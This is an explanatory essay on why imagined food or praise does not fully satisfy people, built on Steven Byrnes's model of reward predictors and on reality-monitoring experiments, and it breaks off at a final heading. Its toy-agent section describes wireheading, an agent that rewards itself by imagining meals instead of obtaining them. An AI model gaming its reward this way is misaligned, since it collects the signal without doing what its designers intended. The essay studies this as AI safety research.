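# Why imagined praise or food does not fully satisfy, and whether a brain-like AI could reward itself by imagining

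## The puzzle and the terms needed to state it

An innate drive is a brain circuit that exists because of our genes and makes certain things rewarding or punishing. Hunger, thirst and aversion to pain are examples. People also seem to have innate social drives, including a drive for approval. Food has a taste and smell, but approval consists of what someone else thinks, and a person has to understand that before it can please them. The drive for approval must therefore respond, at least in part, to an idea. But people can call up ideas whenever they like. A hungry person can picture dinner, and a lonely person can picture a room full of people applauding. If the idea triggers the reward, why does either of them act to get the real thing?

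In practice, people do act. Picturing a meal leaves a hungry person about as hungry as before, and imagined praise is pleasant but not fully satisfying. There are at least five explanations, and several could be true together. Which ones are true also matters for AI. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whose theory of motivation supplies most of the vocabulary below, writes about "brain-like AGI", a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that would learn from rewards, using a learned model of the world, as he argues that brains do. Whether such a system would have the same checks that prevent people from satisfying themselves with imagined rewards depends on what those checks are.

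### Rewards, drives, concepts and predictors

In *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025), a reward is a signal inside the brain that makes the thought or act just before it more likely to recur. The signal can also be negative, in which case it is a punishment. In ordinary speech and much of psychology, the reward is instead the cheese at the end of the maze. Cheese is not a reward in Byrnes's sense, though eating it will probably set off several reward signals in a hungry mouse. The referent is the actual thing that a thought is about, such as the cheese, a real dinner or a real admirer.

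The innate drives that send these signals are mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, at the base of the brain. Byrnes thinks that humans probably have dozens of them. *Two subsystems* (2022, revised 2026), part of the series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, distinguishes these hardwired circuits from the more than 90% of the brain by volume, including the cortex, that starts out producing more or less random output and learns from experience. A hardwired circuit can respond to something that looks or tastes the same in every generation. Mice, for instance, appear to have one that makes them run when it detects an expanding dark shape overhead, which is often a bird. But people learn concepts such as debt and popularity during their lives, and the genes cannot specify in advance which neurons will store them.

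So a drive that responds to a learned concept, such as "my friend admires me", needs something to connect that concept to the hardwired circuits. Byrnes proposes a large set of learned circuits, here called predictors. Each takes in what the person is currently perceiving and thinking, and forecasts one signal of the hardwired circuits, such as goosebumps, pain in the arm, or the release of a stress hormone. Occasionally a ground-truth signal arrives that does not depend on what the person is thinking, such as a taste on the tongue, and the predictor adjusts if its forecast was wrong. With enough experience, it responds to the mere thought of the thing. It sends its output along a fixed line that hardwired circuits can use, whichever neurons hold the concept. One predictor forecasts how good the situation is overall, much like the critic in reinforcement learning (learning from reward by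 trial and error), which estimates how much reward a situation or plan will bring.

Byrnes gives an example in *The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning* (2022, revised 2024), another part of the series. Someone downstairs feels cold, thinks of a sweater, and goes upstairs to put it on. The warmth comes only at the end, so if the brain gave no weight to thoughts, the person would not climb the stairs. The person keeps walking for the thirty seconds it takes because a predictor responds to the idea of being about to put on a sweater, and the hardwired circuits rely on that forecast because they have no better evidence.

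The puzzle is harder because foresight seems to depend on reward from thinking, so we can't easily dismiss that reward as a quirk. Yet someone can think about the sweater just as easily without leaving the chair.

### Why a drive would respond to things merely believed

Thinking can produce a forecast of reward that keeps someone walking, but Byrnes argues that it can also set off the reward signal itself. For example, if you realise that a confusing remark an important person made an hour ago was a compliment, you feel pleased at once, even though nothing new has reached your senses. His *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) makes the same point about compassion. People feel bad when they learn that a friend is suffering, however far away the friend is, so the reward system must have some access to people's beliefs.

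*Social drives 1* uses the example of a spider to explain why evolution would build such a thing. Genes can give an animal a visual circuit that detects a large spider in plain view and triggers a punishment. They cannot do the same for a spider that has crawled behind the sofa, because no sensory pattern corresponds to it. The only link between the two situations is that seeing the spider and knowing that it is behind the sofa involve many of the same concepts.

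Suppose that punishment comes from the visual circuit alone, and that any generalising happens afterwards, in the parts of the brain that learn from rewards and punishments. At first a hidden spider would seem bad, because it resembles a visible one. But encounters with hidden spiders would never bring punishment, so the animal would eventually learn the difference and stop avoiding them. It would also feel better as soon as it closed its eyes, even with the spider still there.

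The alternative is to put a predictor ahead of the punishment. The visual circuit trains the predictor, the predictor's response spreads from spiders the animal sees to spiders it only believes are there, and the hardwired circuits then issue a real punishment in both cases. The animal keeps avoiding hidden spiders because they still feel bad. On Byrnes's model, the predictor need not unlearn its response when the animal shuts its eyes and sees no spider, because the corrections that matter most come when a ground-truth signal arrives, and shutting the eyes need not produce one.

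This argument seems sound when applied to belief. A person who shuts their eyes still believes the spider is there, but a person who pictures a spider in an empty room does not believe one is there. There is a good evolutionary reason for punishment to extend to the hidden spider, and no obvious reason for it to extend to the imagined one. However, a predictor that works by resemblance will tend to respond to both. Byrnes accepts this, and on his account the social rewards spread to situations that people merely imagine.

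The neuron groups that Byrnes proposes for the social drives are hypothetical, so evidence that innate drives use learned forecasts has to come from elsewhere. One of the better cases is a rat experiment he discusses in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024). The rats had never been short of salt. Whenever a small stick popped out of the cage wall, a device sprayed intensely salty water into their mouths, and they learned to loathe the stick; one kept itself pressed against the opposite wall. The experimenters then induced a severe salt deficiency, and the rats were immediately attracted to the stick, though nothing in their experience had taught them to like it. Byrnes thinks that one predictor still gave the stick a bad overall forecast while another forecast salt, and that hardwired circuits treated the forecast of salt as good news because the body was short of it. If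 he is right, an innate drive was using a learned prediction. But the stick was really there, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a rat could reward itself by imagining one.

For approval the evidence is less direct. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) cites 2008 work by Izuma and colleagues as evidence that the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward, tracks social approval much as it tracks other rewards. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) describes the reward system as reacting to being liked or understood much as it reacts to material goods. Such findings show that a learned concept can affect the reward system, but not that an innate drive is responsible, since people might have learned that approval leads to other good things.

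The essay *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* argues instead from behaviour. It says people who seek status can't be pursuing a short list of sights and sounds, because the marks of status vary enormously between cultures and people work for prestige on internet forums where nobody sees a face. The essay contrasts this with male sexual attraction, which stays close to visible features and persists even when a man learns that the woman is infertile. Byrnes replied that the approval drive has to start from face-to-face contact and then spreads to situations with a similar meaning, including online ones. He also wondered whether "status" is just our name for whatever the drive turned out to aim at. That doubt is about how precisely evolution hit a target, and it doesn't affect the more modest claim the puzzle needs, that the drive responds to more than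 raw sensation.

### A toy case

Some invented numbers illustrate how bad the problem could be. Cooking and eating a meal gives an agent 1.0 in reward and takes 0.3 in effort, for a net 0.7. Imagining the meal takes no effort and activates enough of the same concepts for the agent's predictor to output 0.9. If that output is the agent's reward, imagining the meal nets 0.9, more than the 0.7 from cooking and eating it. The reward reinforces the imagining, and the agent keeps doing it until it starves.

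The result holds even if the predictor rates imagined food well below real food. When one daydream is compared with one meal, any reading above 0.7 is enough. Daydreams are quick, so an agent that can fit ten of them into the time it takes to cook and eat needs a reading of only a little over 0.07 from each.

Growing hunger doesn't reliably make the agent eat, either. Suppose that hunger multiplies both the reward from eating and the predictor's reading by some factor *h*. The meal now nets *h* − 0.3 and the daydream 0.9*h*, so the meal yields more once *h* exceeds 3. But an agent that manages two daydreams per meal collects 1.8*h* from them, which is more than the meal nets however hungry the agent gets.

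Writers on AI call this sort of failure wireheading, after the image of a wire that feeds current straight into the brain's reward centres. A wireheading agent gets the reward signal without bringing about what the signal was supposed to track. The toy agent does this by imagining alone, without any tampering, so it is a case of self-rewarding imagination. People and other animals usually eat rather than just imagine eating, so at least one assumption behind the toy agent's numbers must be false of them.

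### Three things called satisfaction

Part of the disagreement over which assumption fails comes from the word "satisfy", which can refer to any of three things that happen when a hungry person eats dinner.

Eating brings both reward and satiation. Reward comes in one or more moments as the food reaches the tongue, while satiation is a reduction in the drive, in this case hunger. A large reward can come with little satiation, since the first mouthful may be the most rewarding of the evening and yet leave the person nearly as hungry as before. The mechanism behind hunger is partly known. In the discussion under *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes describes one group of neurons in the hypothalamus that is active when an animal is hungry and a neighbouring group that is active when it is full. Each group inhibits the other.

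Social drives may satiate too. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review of how the body's internal balance shapes motivation, describes a hypothalamic circuit that seems to keep social contact near a stable level, much as other circuits do for food. Byrnes suggests that even anger works this way, since the winner of a bar fight usually stops once the other man is down.

Finally, there is the fact that what the person wanted has happened. This need not involve any signal in the brain. If a mother wants her son to arrive safely and he does, her wish has come true even if she never hears about it. A false message that he had arrived would give her the pleasure and the relief, but her wish would still be unmet.

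"Imagining dinner does not satisfy" can thus mean that it produces no reward signal, that it does not relieve hunger, or that there is still no dinner. The absence of dinner is certain, but it cannot by itself explain why people get up and cook, because the toy agent has no dinner either and goes on daydreaming. Something has to connect the missing referent to the agent's motivation. The five views differ on what that is, partly because they concern different kinds of satisfaction.

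One view is that signals from the body and senses override the predictor's 0.9 for the imagined meal, so an empty stomach keeps the drive active. Another is that the brain marks imagining as different from perceiving, in which case the predictor would never have given a daydream 0.9. A third is that the predictor's output may start high and fall as the brain learns from repeated daydreams that no meal follows. A fourth is that reward anyone can have at any moment weakens with repetition, whatever its source. The last three views concern the reward signal, and only the first explains much about satiation.

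The fifth view, which Byrnes takes in *Social drives 2*, is about approval and rejects part of the puzzle's premise. Byrnes thinks that imagined approval does reward people, though much more weakly than real approval, and that people reward themselves this way all the time.

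## First view: signals from the body and senses overrule the imagined meal

The toy agent starves because its reward is whatever its predictor outputs. In Byrnes's model of the brain, the predictor only proposes a value, and hardwired circuits with their own information about the body can replace it with a different one. One simple explanation for why people don't substitute imagined meals for real ones is that an empty mouth and stomach cause these circuits to override the predictor.

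### From a thought to a verdict

In Byrnes's model, the cortex first settles on a thought, which means whatever the cortex is doing at that moment, including remembering, planning and deciding to stand up. The senses limit which thoughts are possible. Someone at a desk in Boston can imagine diving off Madagascar, but can't think that they are doing it right now.

Perhaps hundreds of predictors then score the thought at once. Byrnes compares the result to a school report, in which every pupil gets marks in the same subjects. Genes fix the list of subjects, so everyone has a predictor for goosebumps and nobody has one for debt. Experience determines which thoughts get high marks. One of the marks comes from the critic.

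The hardwired circuits combine these marks with information that doesn't depend on thinking, such as pain, taste and the body's energy supply. They release hormones, trigger reflexes and produce an overall evaluation of the thought, which Byrnes calls its valence. If the valence is positive, the thought gets stronger, lasts longer and can start to move the muscles, and if it is negative, the thought disappears and the cortex produces another. Valence therefore serves as the reward signal, although, as with the sweater, it can turn positive well before anything good has happened.

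Byrnes illustrates the combining step with someone who orders a cake for next week while feeling sick. The person knows the nausea will have passed by then. But one predictor responds because the thought of ordering the cake leads to eating, and the hardwired circuits receive direct signals about the nausea, so phoning the bakery feels slightly disgusting. The person may still place the order if the critic's guess is high enough to outweigh the disgust.

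Byrnes presents all this as his current view, not as a consensus among neuroscientists. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls his division of the brain into a learning system and a steering system a "remarkable synthesis". The bank of separate predictors, which matters most here, has less support. Byrnes cites a 2023 study by Lischinsky and colleagues, which found that two small groups of neurons in the amygdala respond in very different circumstances and connect to different cells further along. He would expect this if each predictor had its own wiring, but he says he has no very solid evidence either way.

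### Accepting the guess or overruling it

In what Byrnes calls "defer-to-predictor mode", the hardwired circuits act on a predictor's prediction. In "override mode", they replace it with a value of their own.

His main example is digestive enzymes. The circuits usually follow the predictor, so the body starts making enzymes when a person expects to eat. If food is already in the mouth and there are too few enzymes, the circuits overrule the predictor and increase production. If production has gone on for a long time and no food has come, as might happen with an imagined meal, they stop it whatever the predictor's output.

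In symbols, let *g* be the predictor's guess, *o* the value that the hardwired circuits work out for themselves, and *v* the value that takes effect. Then

*v* = (1 − *w*) × *g* + *w* × *o*

where *w* is 0 when the circuits accept the guess and 1 when they overrule it. Byrnes thinks that real brains probably use values in between, so that the circuits can partly accept a guess. Each signal has its own *w*. The circuits can overrule the guess about enzymes while they accept the critic's guess about how good the thought is.

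The same equation determines what the predictor learns. The predictor adjusts itself so that its guess comes closer to the value of *v* a fraction of a second later. If the thought stays the same and the circuits keep accepting the guess, that later value is the predictor's own output, so there is no error and it learns nothing. When the circuits overrule the guess, the error is *o* − *g*, and the predictor changes. After enough experience, its guess matches the next value the circuits will impose, even if that happens much later. If that value is uncertain, the guess settles on the average. For example, if the next value is a hundred times more likely to be 10 than 0, the predictor will output about 9.9. Byrnes reasoned this through without simulating it, so the details could be wrong.

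A story from the therapist David Burns shows how the circuits might overrule a predictor even when nothing has happened. As a schoolboy Burns was afraid of heights, and a teacher had him stand at the top of a twelve-foot ladder until the fear went away. He was terrified for about fifteen minutes, and then the fear suddenly vanished and did not come back. On Byrnes's reading, the fear predictors sent the same strong signal the whole time, because nothing in the situation had changed. Eventually a hardwired circuit shut down the draining state of alarm, and the resulting error retrained the predictors. This is an interpretation of one anecdote, but it suggests roughly how long such a circuit might take to act.

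### An imagined slice of cake, second by second

Byrnes's running example of a goal is a slice of prinsesstårta, a Swedish layer cake that he had eaten once, two years before. When he took the first bite, taste signals went to his cortex, where he could recognise the flavour, and to his brainstem, where hardwired circuits triggered saliva, hormones and a signal that the food was very good. His predictors had forecast something only mildly pleasant, and the error corrected them. After that, just thinking about eating prinsesstårta made them respond.

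Now suppose he is hungry, has no cake in the house and imagines eating a slice. The timings and values are invented, but the order of events follows the model.

At the start, one predictor forecasts a sweet taste, another forecasts salivation, and the critic outputs 0.9. His mouth is empty, but it would also be empty just before he ate a real slice, so the hardwired circuits have no evidence against these predictions and act on them. His mouth waters, and the thought gets the critic's 0.9.

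Three seconds later, he imagines the fork reaching his lips. If the fork were real, sugar would now touch his tongue, *w* would jump to 1, and the circuits' output would be based on the taste. But no taste signal arrives, and his thought is much the same as before, so the predictors' output doesn't change much either.

After perhaps twenty seconds, the body has been preparing for food that has not come, so the circuits overrule the predictors for saliva and enzymes and stop the preparations. No nutrients have reached the gut, so the circuits that track the body's energy supply have not changed state since he began imagining the meal, and he is still hungry. Later experiments on hunger and thirst neurons are directly relevant here.

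The account is convincing for saliva, enzymes and hunger. To make the daydream itself unrewarding, the circuits would also have to overrule the critic's 0.9, and it is harder to see why they would. If they rejected every good guess that went unconfirmed for twenty seconds, nobody would get to the top of the stairs to fetch a sweater. Byrnes points out that if the circuits regularly accept a predictor's guesses for ten minutes at a stretch, the predictor can learn to forecast ten minutes ahead. Planning a holiday requires them to accept guesses for much longer, but accepting unconfirmed guesses for that long also lets a daydream continue. Saliva and enzymes don't raise this problem because the body doesn't need to start digesting a meal days in advance.

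### Why cake on the plate beats the daydream

Byrnes also argues that the daydream loses because higher-rated thoughts compete with it. He orders thoughts about the cake from idle musing, to a possible plan to get some, to a decision to get it, to a fork on its way to the mouth. The fork usually comes just before the taste, so the critic learns to rate that thought highly. The decision often comes before the fork, and musing sometimes comes before a plan, so the critic gives them some value too, but less. Each step from musing towards eating therefore gets a higher rating, and the higher-rated thought displaces the lower-rated one. If there is a slice on the plate, the plan to eat it displaces any amount of musing about cake.

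The critic can learn such a sequence quickly because some concepts stay active throughout. The thought "I'm getting lunch" is present on the bus to the restaurant and at the first bite of the sandwich, so one lunch may be enough to connect it with food. Textbook versions of this kind of learning instead pass credit back one small time step per attempt. At 0.3 seconds a step, someone would need about ten million holidays to learn to plan one a month ahead.

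Hunger also seems to affect behavior more when food is close. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* describes a 1992 study by Balleine in which rats pressed a lever to gain access to a food tray, then pushed through a flap to reach the food. Rats that had learned the task while hungry still pressed the lever eagerly when tested on a full stomach, but they didn't go through the flap. Rats that had learned it while well fed pressed slowly when tested hungry, but they often went through the flap. Current hunger evidently affected what the rats did at the flap much more than what they did at the lever. The smell of food behind the flap might have been responsible, but a more careful experiment in 1995 again found that closeness to the outcome made a difference.

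Byrnes argues that forecasts of specific bodily events, such as a taste or nausea, fade to almost nothing when the event is more than a few seconds away, while the critic's general guess extends much further ahead. He mentions the psychologist Anthony Dickinson, who ate watermelon in Sicily and was later sick from too much wine. The next morning Dickinson happily set off to find more watermelon, and felt ill only when he got near the stalls.

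If that is right, cake on the plate has two advantages for a hungry person. The critic assigns it a high value, and the prediction of an imminent sweet taste also pushes the hardwired circuits toward a positive evaluation. The thought of eating cake at some later date gets only a modest value from the critic. But this doesn't settle what happens when someone vividly imagines the bite itself, because the predictors respond to thoughts, and a vivid thought of a fork at the lips has a lot in common with the real event.

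One of Byrnes's readers raised a similar problem with the cake example. Vividly imagining the cake surely activates the idea of eating it more strongly than looking up a cash machine to get money for the ingredients, yet looking up the cash machine is more likely to end in cake. Byrnes agreed that the strength of the idea can't be all that matters, and suggested that other signals in the cortex distinguish workable plans from fantasies and that the critic learns to use them. This may well be true, but it brings in the second and third views, because the critic gets no signal from the mouth or gut that a trip to the cash machine is worth more than a fantasy.

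*Social agency*, an essay written in 2023 and posted in 2026, doubts that ordering a cake involves this kind of planning. Its author has often enjoyed cake but never thought of ordering it a week ahead, and suspects that Byrnes picked up the habit from other people. The essay also asks how a brain could learn that ordering leads to cake when the cake comes a week later. Concepts that stay active from the bus to the sandwich partly answer this question. The suggestion about habit is harder to dismiss, and it would help explain why people act, since someone who orders food out of habit doesn't have to choose it over a daydream each time. Still, the author accepts that people have a visceral expectation of eating the cake, so the example of the slice on the plate still holds.

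### Drifting from one pleasant thought to another

Even if a plan to eat scores higher than musing about the same food, the critic could still score a different pleasant thought higher. Another reader asked Byrnes why people don't go from musing about cake to musing about lying under a weighted blanket, and then to something else, and never get anything done. If the brain favours whichever thought scores highest, nothing seems to keep it on one subject long enough to act.

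Byrnes answered by comparing pairs of thoughts. A plan to eat the cake on the plate beats idle musing about cake. Between musing about cake and musing about the blanket, either could win, depending on whether the person is hungry or tired. Between musing about cake and a plan to get under the blanket right now, either could win, but the blanket has the advantage of being available immediately.

He also considered someone who is already under the blanket and thinking about how cosy it is. He suggested that this thought isn't very rewarding. Getting under the blanket brings a short burst of pleasure and leaving it brings some displeasure, but there isn't much in between, and the mind soon wanders, partly out of boredom. Few experiences are pleasant enough to hold people's attention without effort. The reader was largely satisfied, and added that each thought also influences which thought comes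 next, which would help keep a person on one subject.

The reply works best when something good is within reach. It is less helpful for a hungry person with an empty kitchen, who is choosing between daydreams. Overruling doesn't solve the problem either, even if the circuits cut off the reward from a daydream after twenty seconds without any result. Someone who switches from cake to the blanket after fifteen seconds, and to a beach fifteen seconds later, never reaches the limit. Hunger would pull this person's thoughts back to food, since neither the blanket nor the beach relieves it, but hunger alone would not make them get up and buy some. Boredom, which Byrnes appeals to, might, because it could spread to daydreaming as a whole. That explanation would be a form of the fourth view, on which easily available reward wears out, and would not depend specifically on taste or the gut.

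### Approval has no taste bud

Food suits the first view because eating has consequences that the hardwired circuits can detect without the cortex. Sugar touches the tongue within a second of the first bite, and nutrients reach the gut later. Imagining a meal supplies neither, but it can still affect appetite even without these signals. *Thought for food* (Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) found that people who repeatedly imagined eating a food such as cheese went on to eat less of it, because they wanted it less. The paper attributes this to habituation, a weakening response to something repeated, so the result isn't evidence that imagining food can replace eating it.

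This view has much more difficulty with approval. It holds that *o* comes from the hardwired circuits' own information, but on Byrnes's account that information includes the outputs of other predictors, which respond to thoughts. In *Valence series Appendix A*, he describes pleasure as a hardwired signal with dozens to hundreds of predictors among its inputs, including those involved in social feelings. In his clearest example, a person lying alone in bed thinks of something funny and laughs, and the laugh is pleasant. Here a thought has caused the hardwired circuits to overrule the critic. The tongue contributes most of *o* when someone eats cake, but predictors may contribute nearly all of it when someone receives approval. If so, overruling offers little protection against imagination.

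Approval often comes with things the senses can detect, such as a smile or a warm tone of voice, and Byrnes thinks the approval drive starts from face-to-face contact. The first view could therefore explain why praise in person is better than imagined praise. But people are also much happier to receive a letter of praise than to imagine receiving one, even though a letter brings no smile or voice and the hardwired circuits can't read it.

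The absence of a signal is also much weaker evidence about approval than about food. An empty mouth is good evidence that a person isn't eating. But someone whose friend admires them spends most of the day without a sign of it, so the lack of a sign is hardly any evidence of what the friend thinks. If it were enough to overrule the thought of being admired, the pleasure would end whenever the friend left the room, just as an animal that shut its eyes would stop fearing a spider.

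## Second view: the brain marks imagining as different from perceiving

A real letter of praise differs from an imagined one in that the reader knows it is real. Perhaps the brain keeps track of which experiences come from the world and which it has made up, and the circuits that issue reward use that information. If the toy agent's brain marked its imagined meals as imagined, its predictor could give them much less than 0.9.

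### A cat that isn't on the desk

The senses limit what a person can think, and this limit would help the brain tell imagining from perceiving. Byrnes can imagine seeing a cat on his empty desk, but he can't think that he is really looking at one, and he counts these as different thoughts. Likewise, someone alone in a room can picture an audience but can't think that people are applauding right now.

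This matters for reward because a predictor could respond strongly to hearing applause and weakly to picturing it, if the two are different states of the cortex.

People also can't get around the limit by deciding to believe in the cat. Byrnes explains in *Valence series 3. Valence & Beliefs* (2023) that the brain's model of the world learns by predicting the next sensory input and correcting its errors, and that the pleasantness of the outcome doesn't affect the correction. He describes someone who spends all day opening their wallet, expecting each time to find it full of cash. People don't do this because seeing an empty wallet corrects the belief, even though the cash would have been welcome.

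In *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, the blogger Scott Alexander similarly thinks that brain regions that choose actions learn from reward, while regions that identify what is there mostly don't. Recognising a lion is unpleasant, so if the visual cortex learned from good and bad outcomes, it would learn to stop recognising lions, and you would fail to escape them.

The arrangement has a gap, because finding things out takes action. If you notice a yellowish blob at the edge of your vision, you have to turn your head to see whether it is a lion, and a bad outcome can discourage head-turning like any other action. Most people would turn anyway, but plenty of people who suspect they are behind on their taxes avoid opening the file. Alexander speculates that the brain handles something as new as taxes partly with regions that learn from reward. If it used only those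 regions, people could train themselves to believe their taxes were done, and no letter from the tax office could convince them otherwise. Even if those regions did only 5% of the processing, that might be enough to teach people not to check.

In *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*, one of Alexander's readers disputed the mechanism. According to this reader, the brain learns to predict how good each situation is, then acts to reach better ones. That correction seems right, but people could still avoid the tax file because their brains predict that it will be bad.

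Byrnes describes the same loophole. Someone who wants to believe that socialists are violent can't simply decide to believe it, but can search for stories about violent socialists and read the top fifty. He adds that most people don't deceive themselves about whether they packed an umbrella, because they get wet if they're wrong. They deceive themselves much more about politics, where a false belief has no immediate consequences for them.

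Beliefs about what other people think of us seem more like beliefs about politics than beliefs about whether we need an umbrella. Someone who wants a friend's admiration can reread the friend's warmest messages and avoid asking whether the friend admires them. They then sincerely believe that the friend does, so marking imagined things as imagined would not reduce the pleasure of that belief. At best, this view explains why make-believe fails to satisfy, but it does not rule out people rewarding themselves with flattering mistakes.

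### One signal and a threshold

Psychologists call distinguishing perceived experiences from imagined ones "reality monitoring", a term that originally concerned memory. *The Generative Adversarial Brain* recounts that Marcia Johnson and her collaborators pointed out that mental images leave traces in memory, so some mechanism has to distinguish these from traces of real events. Johnson and Carol Raye proposed in 1981 that people infer where a memory came from by its qualities. Memories of real events tend to contain more sensory detail and more about the time and place, while memories of imagined events contain more traces of the mental work that produced them.

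Nadine Dijkstra and Stephen Fleming, neuroscientists at University College London, study the same problem as it arises in the moment. Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, propose that imagining and seeing feed into a single signal:

*P* = *V* + α*X*

Here *V* is the strength of the mental image, *X* is the strength of the signal from outside, and α is the weight on that signal. If the total *P* exceeds a threshold *T*, the person takes the experience to be real. People can usually tell imagining from perceiving this way, because mental images are weaker than sights. In their simulations, Dijkstra and Fleming set *T* at 2.5, the average vividness of imagery in the model.

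For example, suppose α is 1 and someone looking at a blank, flickering screen imagines left-tilted stripes with a strength of 1.5. The total is 1.5, so the person knows the stripes are imaginary. If faint left-tilted stripes with a strength of 1.2 then appear on the screen, the total rises to 2.7 and the person reports real stripes. Without the mental image, the person would not have noticed them. Someone whose mental image reached a strength of 2.8 would report stripes even on a blank screen.

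The brain might instead use the intention to imagine. It could treat anything that matches what it is trying to picture as self-generated and discount it, much as people discount the visual motion caused by their own eye movements. A famous 1910 experiment by Mary Cheves West Perky seemed to support this. She asked people to imagine objects on a wall while she secretly projected faint pictures of those objects onto it, and all of them mistook the pictures for their own imaginings. If intention works this way, imagining stripes should make real ones harder to notice, so that *P* = α*X* − *V*.

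To test these accounts, Dijkstra and Fleming needed people who didn't suspect that anything real might appear, so each person could take only one critical trial. They recruited 400 people online and kept 272, mostly dropping those who couldn't tell the faint patterns apart in a later test. Each person imagined tilted stripes ten times while looking at visual noise, and rated each image's vividness from 1 to 5. On the tenth trial, real stripes gradually appeared. When the real stripes had the same tilt as the imagined ones, 41% of people said they were real, compared with 25% when the tilt was different. In the matching group, people who said the stripes were real rated their imagery on that trial as more vivid than those who didn't (3.12 against 2.16). Both results fit the adding rule and contradict the subtracting one.

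When asked about their imagery, some participants might have mistakenly rated the stripes on the screen. The second experiment, with 339 people, ruled this out by never showing any stripes. People who wrongly reported seeing real stripes still rated their imagery as more vivid, averaging 2.8 against 2.29 for the others.

Two results don't fit the simple version of the rule. With a threshold equal to the average vividness, people should mistake about half of all purely imagined stripes for real ones, but only about 12% of people in the second experiment made that mistake. The simulations were meant to predict the direction of the differences, and a higher threshold would lower the rate. The other result is harder to explain. In the matching group of the first experiment, the people who dismissed the real stripes as imaginary had reported more vivid imagery on the earlier trials. Under one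 fixed threshold, they should have been more likely to call the stripes real. Dijkstra and Fleming suggest that vivid imagery makes it harder to set a good threshold, so perhaps some of these people had set theirs too high.

### Where in the brain the sorting might happen

*A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality* (2025), by Dijkstra and colleagues, used a brain scanner to look for the combined signal. According to a summary from the company CogniFit, *Study Reveals How the Brain Distinguishes Between Imagination and Reality*, the study had 26 participants with an average age of 23. On each trial they imagined stripes with a particular tilt, watched visual noise that contained faint stripes half the time, and said whether they had seen any. They also rated how vivid their imagery was.

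Activity in the fusiform gyrus, a visual region near the temples, rose with both the strength of the pattern on the screen and the vividness of what people imagined. From trial to trial, it also predicted when people would mistake their imagery for a real pattern. An older memory experiment, *Neural Processes Underlying Memory Attribution on a Reality monitoring Task*, found something similar. Sixteen people pictured objects, saw photographs of half of them, and later tried to recall which objects they had seen in a photograph. Fusiform activity was associated with judging that they had seen a photograph, whether or not they had.

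Frontal areas, including the anterior insula, seem to turn the graded signal into a yes-or-no judgment. Nobody has yet shown that the fusiform signal causes that judgment. Dijkstra told Scientific American, in *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality*, that the team plans to stimulate the region and see whether things seem more or less real, but that this is technically very difficult.

Strength is probably not the only cue. Dijkstra herself points out that someone who imagines a pink elephant very vividly still won't think it is real, because there are no pink elephants. *Imagery*, a 2026 paper, notes that people can form vivid images of impossible objects, and can often summon and move their images in a way they can't with real things. Control isn't decisive either, because people don't usually mistake images for reality even when the images come to mind uninvited. Dijkstra, Fleming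 and Shea (2026), in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, conclude that the brain must weigh several such cues flexibly, depending on the task.

*A neuronal basis for mental imagery* (Fleming and Dijkstra, 2026) discusses recordings that Wadia and colleagues made from single neurons in people with epilepsy. About 40% of the neurons that responded to particular objects when the patients saw them became active again when the patients imagined them. A computer could tell seeing from imagining using only a few neurons, so their activity carries that information, but Fleming and Dijkstra write that it is still unknown how the brain makes the distinction. In *How does your brain know what’s real?*, Ekhlasi, Olsson and colleagues (2026) are testing whether the brain has a dedicated signal for reality, separate from vividness. Their analysis of existing scans identified three candidate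 regions, including one in the prefrontal cortex.

Striped patterns are also very different from praise. Northwestern University's *imagination is more than sensory replay* (2026) describes brain scans of people imagining more natural scenes and speech. Imagining overlapped with perceiving mainly in high-level regions that aren't tied to one sense, and imagined speech engaged the brain's language network. Much imagined praise consists of words, so a threshold in the visual system may be largely irrelevant to it.

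### Would the reward circuits use the mark?

Even if the brain perfectly distinguishes imagining from perceiving, the circuits that issue reward might ignore the distinction. An example from Byrnes suggests that some hardwired circuits do ignore it. He can make himself tear up by thinking of kittens shivering in cold rain. He knows the kittens aren't real, but a predictor has learned that this thought tends to come before crying, so the thought alone can bring on tears.

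The brain also has a good reason not to cancel the value of everything it imagines. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea use the example of tea-flavoured jelly. Most people have never eaten it, but they can combine the taste of tea with the texture of jelly and get some sense of whether they would like it. This only works if the imagined taste goes through the same evaluation as a real one. They add that a person should not imagine the jelly and conclude that they have had enough sweets for the day, so the brain should keep imagined food from producing satiation.

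Applying the same discount to everything imagined doesn't work for the toy agent. Suppose the agent multiplies its predictor's 0.9 by some fraction *d* whenever the meal is imaginary. A meal it is planning to cook is imaginary too, and the agent will only start cooking if 0.9*d* is more than the 0.3 of effort, so *d* must be above one third. But ten daydreams fit into the time of one real meal, and for these to be worth less than the meal's 0.7, *d* must be below about 0.08. No single value meets both conditions. The brain would need to discount fantasies heavily and plans only slightly, and marking both as "imagined" doesn't distinguish them.

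One experiment bears fairly directly on the step from perception to reward. In *Aesthetic experiences across visual perception and mental imagery*, Kathofer, Lamm and colleagues (2025) showed 34 people pictures of faces and representational artworks. The participants looked at each picture for 15 seconds and rated how pleasurable, beautiful and moving it was. Then they closed their eyes, imagined the same picture for 15 seconds and rated it again. Imagined pictures gave slightly less pleasure overall, but the difference nearly disappeared when people rated their imagery as highly vivid.

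These participants knew they were imagining, and it didn't spoil their pleasure. That counts against the idea that the brain automatically withholds reward from anything it has marked as imagined. However, brain scans of 30 of the participants showed that the pattern of activity in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the ventral striatum closely associated with reward, depended mostly on whether people were seeing or imagining the picture. Kathofer and colleagues estimated that the experience itself contributed only about 20%. So information about whether a picture is seen or imagined seems to reach a reward region without making much difference to how pleasant people say the experience is.

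I would be wrong to read too much into either result.

People had their eyes open in one condition and closed in the other, which could account for some of the difference in the scans. They also rated each imagined picture less than a minute after rating the real one, so the earlier rating may have carried over. Paintings are also an unusually favourable case for imagination, because their appeal lies largely in how they look, and a good mental image preserves that. Praise pleases people because someone else meant it, and imagined praise lacks that however vivid it is.

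### Praise that nobody sees or hears

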